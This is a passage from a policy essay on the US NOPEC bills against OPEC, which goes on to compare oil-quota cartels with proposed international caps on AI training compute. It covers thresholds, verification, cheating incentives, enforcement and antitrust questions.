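Members of Congress have been trying since 2000 to remove these obstacles with the No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels Act, or NOPEC. The bills would add a section to the Sherman Act making it illegal for a foreign state to act with others to limit oil production or fix oil prices. According to the official summary in Congress Docket's *H.R. 3081 NOPEC*, the 2023 House version also covers natural gas and requires that the collective action affect the American market.

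The table shows how the Senate bill introduced in 2021 would have dealt with each obstacle.

| Obstacle | Position now | Under NOPEC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A foreign state may not be a "person" under the Sherman Act | Unsettled | The act would cover foreign states expressly |
| Sovereign immunity | Depends on whether a quota is commercial | A new exception would remove it |
| Act of state doctrine | Narrower since 1990, but the Fifth Circuit applied it in 2011 | Courts could not use it to decline the case |
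| Political question doctrine | The main ground in *Spectrum* | Courts could not use it to decline the case |
| Foreign government compulsion | Protects companies acting under a real order | Courts could not use it to decline the case |

Congress may not be able to abolish the political question doctrine this way, because the Fifth Circuit treated it as a constitutional limit on courts. But the bill would remove most of the reasons for applying it. Judges would have a statute written for oil cartels, and hearing a case would no longer mean overriding the elected branches, because Congress would have authorised it and the executive would have brought it.

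NOPEC would not have helped the union, Prewitt or the petrol retailers, because only the Justice Department could sue under the 2009 version that the Fifth Circuit discussed. The judges took this as evidence of a consensus in Washington against private suits. An unpassed bill is weak evidence of that, since Congress had already given private buyers the right to sue under the antitrust laws, and its members were proposing NOPEC because diplomacy had not stopped OPEC.

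The bills have often been popular in Congress. In 2007 a version passed the House by 345 votes to 72 and the Senate by 70 to 23, according to Fortune's *Congress Is Again Pushing a Bill That Lets the U.S. Sue OPEC* (2018). President Bush had threatened a veto, and those margins were large enough to override one, but Congress never sent him the measure. President Obama also threatened a veto. On 5 May 2022, when oil was expensive after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved NOPEC by 17 votes to 4. The bill had sponsors from both parties, according to *Anti-OPEC Legislation Advances in Senate* (Amato, 2022). The full Senate did not vote on it.

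New versions of the NOPEC bill in 2023 got no further than referral to committee, according to Congress Docket and its page on the Senate bill, *S. 678 NOPEC*. They lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. No NOPEC bill appears to be pending in the present Congress, which sits until January 2027.

### Would a lawsuit make oil cheaper?

Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's main sponsor, argued for it in a letter to President Biden, who had co-sponsored a similar bill as a senator in 2006. Grassley wrote that OPEC's stated mission of coordinating its members' policies is collusion by definition, and that the Justice Department should be able to act when it harms American drivers. He added that OPEC holds about 82 percent of the world's proven oil reserves. That figure exaggerates OPEC's power over prices, because its share of production is less than half as large and its members have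 had reasons to overstate their reserves.

SAFE's *No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels Act (NOPEC)*, from a group that campaigns for American energy security, predicts fewer sudden price swings if the law curbs OPEC. Axios' *NOPEC bill risks volatile oil prices and blowback from U.S. allies* (2019) predicts more. Prices collapsed when quotas broke down in 1986 and 2020, which supports Axios' prediction, at least for the short run. Without an agreement, exporters would also have less reason to keep idle wells for emergencies. Supporters could fairly answer that OPEC's members caused both price wars themselves, and that a market without quotas would not be exposed to their breakdown.

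A legal victory would also be difficult to turn into more oil, because American courts cannot control production in Saudi Arabia. They could impose fines, and OPEC's secretary general warned members in 2021 that the United States might collect them by seizing members' property in the United States or elsewhere, according to Hart Energy. A country with American refineries and investments would have to weigh the risk of losing them against the income it gained from limiting production, while a country with no American assets could ignore the judgment. Countries already pumping all they can, as many in OPEC+ were in 2025, could not increase production even if a court ruled against them.

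Opponents fear retaliation most. Hart Energy reported in 2019 that international oil companies and their lobby groups had warned that the law would expose American companies and the U.S. government to it. If the United States removed other countries' immunity for decisions about oil, they could do the same to the United States. SweetCrude Reports pointed out in 2022 that Washington was itself influencing the market by releasing record amounts of oil from its emergency reserve. Those releases added supply, whereas a cartel cuts it, but a foreign court applying its own law could still treat the two as similar. Texas's actions would resemble a cartel's much more closely if the state ever again limited production in step with other governments, as Sitton proposed in 2020.

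Rice University's *Baker Institute experts* (2019) raises a related worry, that NOPEC would make American law enforcement abroad look less legitimate. This seems most likely if the attorney general sued some exporters and spared others for political reasons, which the bill would allow. That discretion is also the bill's main safeguard, because a president could keep the threat of a suit without ever carrying it out.

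Presidents have nevertheless shown little enthusiasm for the power to sue OPEC. They can now tell an angry public that the law does not let them sue. If NOPEC were in force, they would be responsible for every decision not to sue, and Saudi Arabia would have to treat every investigation as an act of policy. In 2026, the Trump administration pressed Iraq and Venezuela to consider leaving OPEC, which did not require a new law, a lawsuit or a public explanation.

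## What oil quotas suggest for an international cap on AI compute

Some researchers want governments to agree to cap the computing power, or "compute", that developers use to train AI systems. Training takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, and systems trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The researchers fear that people could lose control of systems far more capable than today's, and they think a cap would give scientists time to learn how to make such systems safe.

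Compute is usually measured in FLOP, with one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation by a computer. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council that could change the limits.

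DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much compute as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. People could keep using existing systems but could not train new ones on that scale. The draft would also restrict research that makes AI more capable and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

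*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set a strict limit on training: the draft by Scher's team; the plan for a global "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025); *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

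| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because, as they admit, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

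No international cap on AI compute is in force. The European Union's AI law uses a FLOP threshold, but crossing it only brings closer scrutiny. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and governments do not seem to have opened formal talks on a FLOP limit since. The London think tank Chatham House finds that no international institution has made substantial progress on governing AI.

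Interest has nevertheless grown. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), attracted little official response. But in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international system for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). President Trump rejected calls for regulation that September.

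### Comparisons with OPEC so far

Few people have compared AI governance with OPEC, and none in much detail. Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest. They want governments to limit AI training and set production quotas for advanced AI chips, and they cite OPEC as one model because it adjusts output as conditions change. Their other model is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs. But they leave OPEC out of their discussion of historical lessons, where they call the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons the strongest precedents.

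In September 2026 the business journalist Hoffman doubted that AI companies would form a cartel to slow down, because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted no part of one and technology executives are used to cutthroat competition (*An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*). Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, accused the big AI companies of wanting "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026).

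None of these writers examines how well OPEC's members kept to their quotas, so the comparisons below are inferences from the oil record unless a source is named.

### The incentive to break a compute cap

An oil quota raises its members' revenue when they all comply. In the ten-producer example, each earned $70 million a day if everyone complied and $60 million if nobody did. A compute cap costs its members money from the first day, in exchange for a lower risk of disaster. Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their plan, including lost benefits from better AI, losses for industry and investors, and the end of America's technological lead.

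Whether a government gains by breaking the cap depends on how dangerous it thinks the forbidden systems are. Suppose ten countries could each train a system above the limit and gain $60 billion by doing so, and a catastrophe would cost every country $10 trillion. If one system adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, it costs each country $30 billion on average.

| Risk added by each system (percentage points) | Result for a country that breaks the cap alone | Result for each country if all ten break it |
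| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | Gains $57 billion | Gains $30 billion |
| 0.3 | Gains $30 billion | Loses $240 billion |
| 1 | Loses $40 billion | Loses $940 billion |

In the middle row, the countries are in the same position as oil producers: each gains by breaking the agreement, but all of them lose if everyone does. In the top row, the cap is not worth having. In the bottom row, a country would harm itself by breaking the cap even if it were never caught, so governments that believed the figure in that row would need little policing.

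The sums are invented, and a price on human extinction means very little, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact amounts. With these amounts, the prisoner's dilemma arises when the added risk is between 0.06 and 0.6 points. If only two countries could train such systems, it would arise only between 0.3 and 0.6, because each would bear half of the harm it caused. The United States and China are in a similar position to a large oil producer, which has more reason than a small one to respect its quota.

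Oil ministers can look up the price of oil daily, but nobody can observe the risk from an AI system that does not exist yet. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. That figure covers AI in general, though, and a government deciding whether to exceed its cap needs to know how much danger one more system would add. Two governments could sign the same agreement while disagreeing about which row of the table is correct.

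A compute cap that worked would also produce no visible reward. OPEC's members could see the price recover in 1999 after they cut output, but if a cap on compute prevented a disaster, sceptics could say there had never been any danger.

A compute cap is easier to accept than an oil quota in one respect. An idle oil well earns nothing, which is why the United Arab Emirates resented its unused capacity. A chip barred from large training runs can still run existing AI systems for paying customers, so its owner loses only part of the chip's value.

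An oil producer gains from exceeding its quota only while it keeps doing so, whereas an AI developer that exceeds a compute cap once can copy the finished system and use it for years. OPEC+ asks a country that overproduces to pump less later, which roughly offsets the extra barrels, but training less the next year would not undo a system that already exists.

### One ceiling or national shares

OPEC's members fought over baselines for decades because each country's quota was a share of a total. The strict FLOP limits avoid this by applying the same ceiling to every training run, wherever it takes place, so nobody has to decide whether China should get a larger share than France.

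However, some parties object to an equal limit more than others. In 1931 Texas gave every well in the East Texas field the same limit, and the owners of the best wells resisted. A ceiling on new AI training would let the countries with the strongest systems keep using them while forbidding other countries to build systems as strong. Libya refused a limit in 1965 because its industry was young and still growing, and a country behind in AI could object for the same reason.

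A ceiling on each run also doesn't limit total compute. A country with ten times as many chips could carry out ten times as many permitted runs and serve that many more users. If governments wanted to limit the total as well, they would have to divide it among themselves, and they would argue over baselines again.

Countries would first dispute what to count. The research group Epoch AI, as cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and attributes 1.12 million to China. China's share would be about 5.5 percent if based on existing chips and about 17 percent if based on population. A formula based on chips would also reward countries for buying as many as possible before the counting date, much as OPEC+'s capacity review rewards members for drilling new wells.

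Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that places such as the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan agree on chip production quotas and divide them among their own companies. These quotas would raise the same problem among manufacturers, because a government whose companies were about to open new factories would want a baseline that included those factories.

Tradable permits are another way to share out a total. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that companies would perform fewer operations under such a system. Trading lets permits move to whoever values them most, but unless governments auction them all, somebody still has to decide who gets them at the start. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) warns that early carbon markets issued too many permits. OPEC+ similarly gave countries quotas larger than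 they could produce.

The draft by Scher's team also differs from OPEC in how members make decisions. OPEC requires unanimity, which let Iraq hold up the capacity review in November 2026. The American and Chinese council would keep the number of vetoes small, but it would ask all other countries to accept limits they had little say in.

### Counting chips instead of barrels

An exporter has to move its oil out of the country, usually in tankers that outsiders can track. A trained AI system can be sent abroad over a cable or used in the country where it was trained. Inspectors therefore cannot measure the AI systems themselves, and have to monitor the chips and how people use them.

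Making new chips depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. OPEC has never had anything like this, since no single company supplies equipment that every oil well needs.

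Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has identified house only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips may remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

Satellites can reliably spot a data centre by its cooling towers or large chillers if it uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. One image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips may escape notice if its owner is trying to hide it.

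How much this matters depends on the limit. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each proposed limit, assuming each chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, about half of an H100's rated speed.

| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 231 days | 6.3 years | 634 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 231 days | 63 years |
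| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 231 days |

A government could enforce a limit of 10^27 operations by finding only the largest sites, but to enforce a limit of 10^24 it would also have to find sites that look like ordinary buildings. Lower limits are therefore harder to verify, which is presumably why Scher's team would allow no more than 16 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations.

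Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. This slows training because the chips have to exchange data over longer distances, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect better methods to make distributed training easier, perhaps even on consumer hardware. Inspectors might then have to look for connections among many small sites.

Inspectors would have to check how the chips are used as well as find them, since the same chips can run permitted systems or train forbidden ones. The draft by Scher's team would give inspectors continuous physical access at first, and later rely on tamper-resistant devices in the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no such device is yet reliable enough to enforce an agreement.

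OPEC+ can tolerate rough measurement. If outside estimates miss 100,000 barrels a day, the price hardly changes, and one country's shortfall can offset another's excess. A compute cap would have to hold for every training run, because a single violation in 1,000 runs might be the one the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

When OPEC's members hold back oil, producers outside the group can pump more to replace it. A compute cap has a similar weakness even if every country joins it. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with fewer operations, so the systems that can be trained under a fixed limit become more capable every year.

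Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability halves each year. If the limit stayed at 10^24 FLOP, then after three years and four months a developer could train a system within it that takes 10^25 today. To hold capability constant, governments would have to halve the limit every year, and after five years it would be about 3 × 10^22.

Lowering the limit would make hidden sites much harder to find. A hundred chips would take 231 days to exceed the original limit but only about a week to exceed the new one. Even the 16 chips that anyone could keep without monitoring would exceed it in about a month and a half. Governments would have to reduce that allowance too, and inspect a growing number of small owners.

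Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly, and lower it when a system needs less compute than before to reach a given score on a set of tests. Texas revised its total every month, so frequent changes are possible. But the Texas commission could raise allowables as well as cut them, and OPEC's members look forward to larger quotas when demand grows. A compute limit would mostly go down, and each reduction would outlaw something companies had been doing legally.

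Scher's team would address the problem by restricting research on better algorithms. OPEC never tried to stop outsiders from looking for oil, and would have had no means to do so. The team proposes interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. These measures could probably expose a large research programme, but a small group working on an idea would be harder to detect than a data centre.

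A cap might even speed up the erosion. High oil prices encouraged companies to drill in the North Sea and in American shale. Similarly, developers who are not allowed to use more compute have a stronger reason to use their allowance more efficiently.

### Punishing a violation

Saudi Arabia's 1986 price war cost other exporters a great deal of money, but the damage was temporary and they returned to negotiations within months. If countries punished a violation of a compute cap in the same way, every country would train larger systems itself, causing the danger the cap was meant to prevent.

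The prospect of such a collapse could still deter some governments. In the middle row of the earlier table, a country gained $30 billion if it broke the cap alone but lost $240 billion if the other nine followed. A government that believed those figures and expected to be found out would keep to the cap. But the governments most likely to cheat would be those that thought the danger exaggerated, and the prospect of collapse would not deter them.

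Cutting off the supply of chips looks more useful, because it hurts the violator without adding to the risk. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that governments cut off a country that breaks the rules from new chips, chipmaking machines, design software and updates. Scher's team adds economic sanctions and visa bans. These measures are closer to the Connally Hot Oil Act, which stopped illegal Texas oil from crossing state lines, than to a price war.

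Arab officials proposed a world version of that law in 1967, but it depended on importers turning away cheap oil. Chip controls would also require a sacrifice, since the exporting countries would lose sales, but they are more realistic because only a few countries have to cooperate and some already restrict chip exports.

The controls have two limits. Chips a country already owns keep working, so cutting off new ones would slow a violator but not stop it. The threat of a cutoff also works mainly against countries that depend on imports, and Taiwan and the Netherlands are unlikely to cut off the United States.

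A fine has to exceed $300 billion to deter a country that would gain $30 billion by cheating and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* points out that larger fines deter cheating but may also discourage developers from joining, whereas better detection doesn't have that drawback. The same probably holds for governments, which could refuse to sign an agreement that exposed them to such a large fine, especially if inspectors might accuse them wrongly.

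### If a major power leaves

OPEC survived the departure of the United Arab Emirates, and its remaining members can make up for the loss by cutting their own production further. In AI, one country's extra restraint cannot make up for another's lack of it. If China trained a dangerous system, the United States could not offset the danger by training smaller ones.

A compute cap would probably not survive the departure of either the United States or China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up if both countries paused but did not restrain anyone else.

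Company leaders take a similar view. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every company and country joined, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the employees' petition in July, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued against restricting advanced AI to a few institutions, Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* reported. Meta could undermine a voluntary slowdown by continuing to expand, as American shale producers undermined OPEC+ cuts by pumping more oil.

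A departing country would also keep its chips. With a million H100-equivalents working together, it could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour and one of 10^27 FLOP in 23 days. The Emirates gave OPEC three days' notice of its departure. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and a similar period would help a compute cap only if inspectors stayed and large training runs remained banned until the period ended.

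### Agreements between companies and limits set by governments

The antitrust law that the machinists' union tried to use against OPEC is already a concern for AI companies. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. He asked the American government to mediate, or at least to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

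Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. OpenAI's head of policy then disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

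The plaintiffs want an injunction and three times their losses. Their evidence is almost entirely public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. That is a little harsh, since a cautious company would also ask permission before agreeing to anything.

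The subscribers avoid most of the obstacles that defeated the union. They buy directly from the companies they are suing, so the rule against indirect buyers does not apply. The defendants are American companies, which have no sovereign immunity and are easy to serve. But the subscribers still have to prove an agreement among the companies. Four executives can all say that slower progress would be wise without agreeing to delay anything. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

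If there was an agreement, good intentions would probably not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that price competition among engineers would endanger public safety. Alexander argues that the companies' fears are sincere, since their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies that could profit from them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but the law on price fixing doesn't give much weight to motive either way.

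*IAM v. OPEC* still binds federal courts in California, but it will not help Anthropic or OpenAI. It protects only what foreign governments do on their own territory, and nobody claims that a foreign government told either company to slow down.

A cap set by governments would be much easier to defend in court. If China forbade its companies to train systems above a limit, an American customer who sued over worse Chinese chatbots would be asking a court to judge a Chinese law that applied in China. The cap would also be easier to classify as an act of government than OPEC's pricing, because China would be regulating companies rather than agreeing on what to charge for its own product.

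| Arrangement | Would *IAM* protect it? |
| --- | --- |
| Companies agree among themselves to slow down | No |
| One company slows down on its own | It needs no protection, because there is no agreement |
| A foreign government limits training on its own territory | Probably |
| Several governments agree on a limit and each enforces it at home | Probably, though the Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine |
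| American companies obey a limit set by Congress | It needs no protection, because Congress would have authorised it |
| Companies slow down after a foreign government merely asks them to | Probably not |

The answers in the table are inferences, since no court has considered a compute cap. Quotas on chip production would be more exposed to American antitrust suits than limits on training. If Taiwan and South Korea agreed to make fewer chips, the price would rise, and an American data centre company that bought directly from the manufacturers would be in the same position as a refiner buying Saudi crude. The manufacturers could plead foreign government compulsion only if their governments had ordered the cuts.

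Companies that want to coordinate before governments act would need the waiver that Amodei requested. Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would agree to one. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), an American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, where there is nobody to ask for one.

### Is arms control the closer model?

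Many researchers would object that oil is the wrong comparison, because OPEC's members limit output to make money, whereas a compute cap, like an arms control treaty, is meant to prevent a disaster. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

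The objection is strong on verification. OPEC's accountants could not get into some members' oil facilities, while nuclear inspectors have cameras, sensors and access to declared sites. In the early 2000s, nuclear inspectors uncovered undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran. The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted inspections under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles. According to *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, they destroyed 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles, 2,692 in total.

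Arms control is also a better guide than oil quotas to what would happen if a major power left. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons, but the treaty continued without it. The INF Treaty had only two sides, and it ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. A cap that depended on the United States and China would be closer to the INF Treaty in this respect.

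Unlike the missiles that the two governments destroyed, advanced AI earns companies billions of dollars, and those companies would press their governments for higher limits every year. A government trying to restrain a leading AI company would therefore face something closer to Kazakhstan's trouble with the consortium at Tengiz than to anything in the history of missile treaties.

Nuclear treaties also had less trouble with limits going out of date. The amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, so inspectors can look for roughly the same quantities for decades. A FLOP limit would need frequent revision, and oil producers have far more experience revising limits than arms control negotiators do.

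Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that gave up nuclear weapons gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. A compute agreement could offer chips and AI services on similar terms, since most countries have to import their advanced AI chips. OPEC had no such bargain to offer its members, because each of them already had its own oil.
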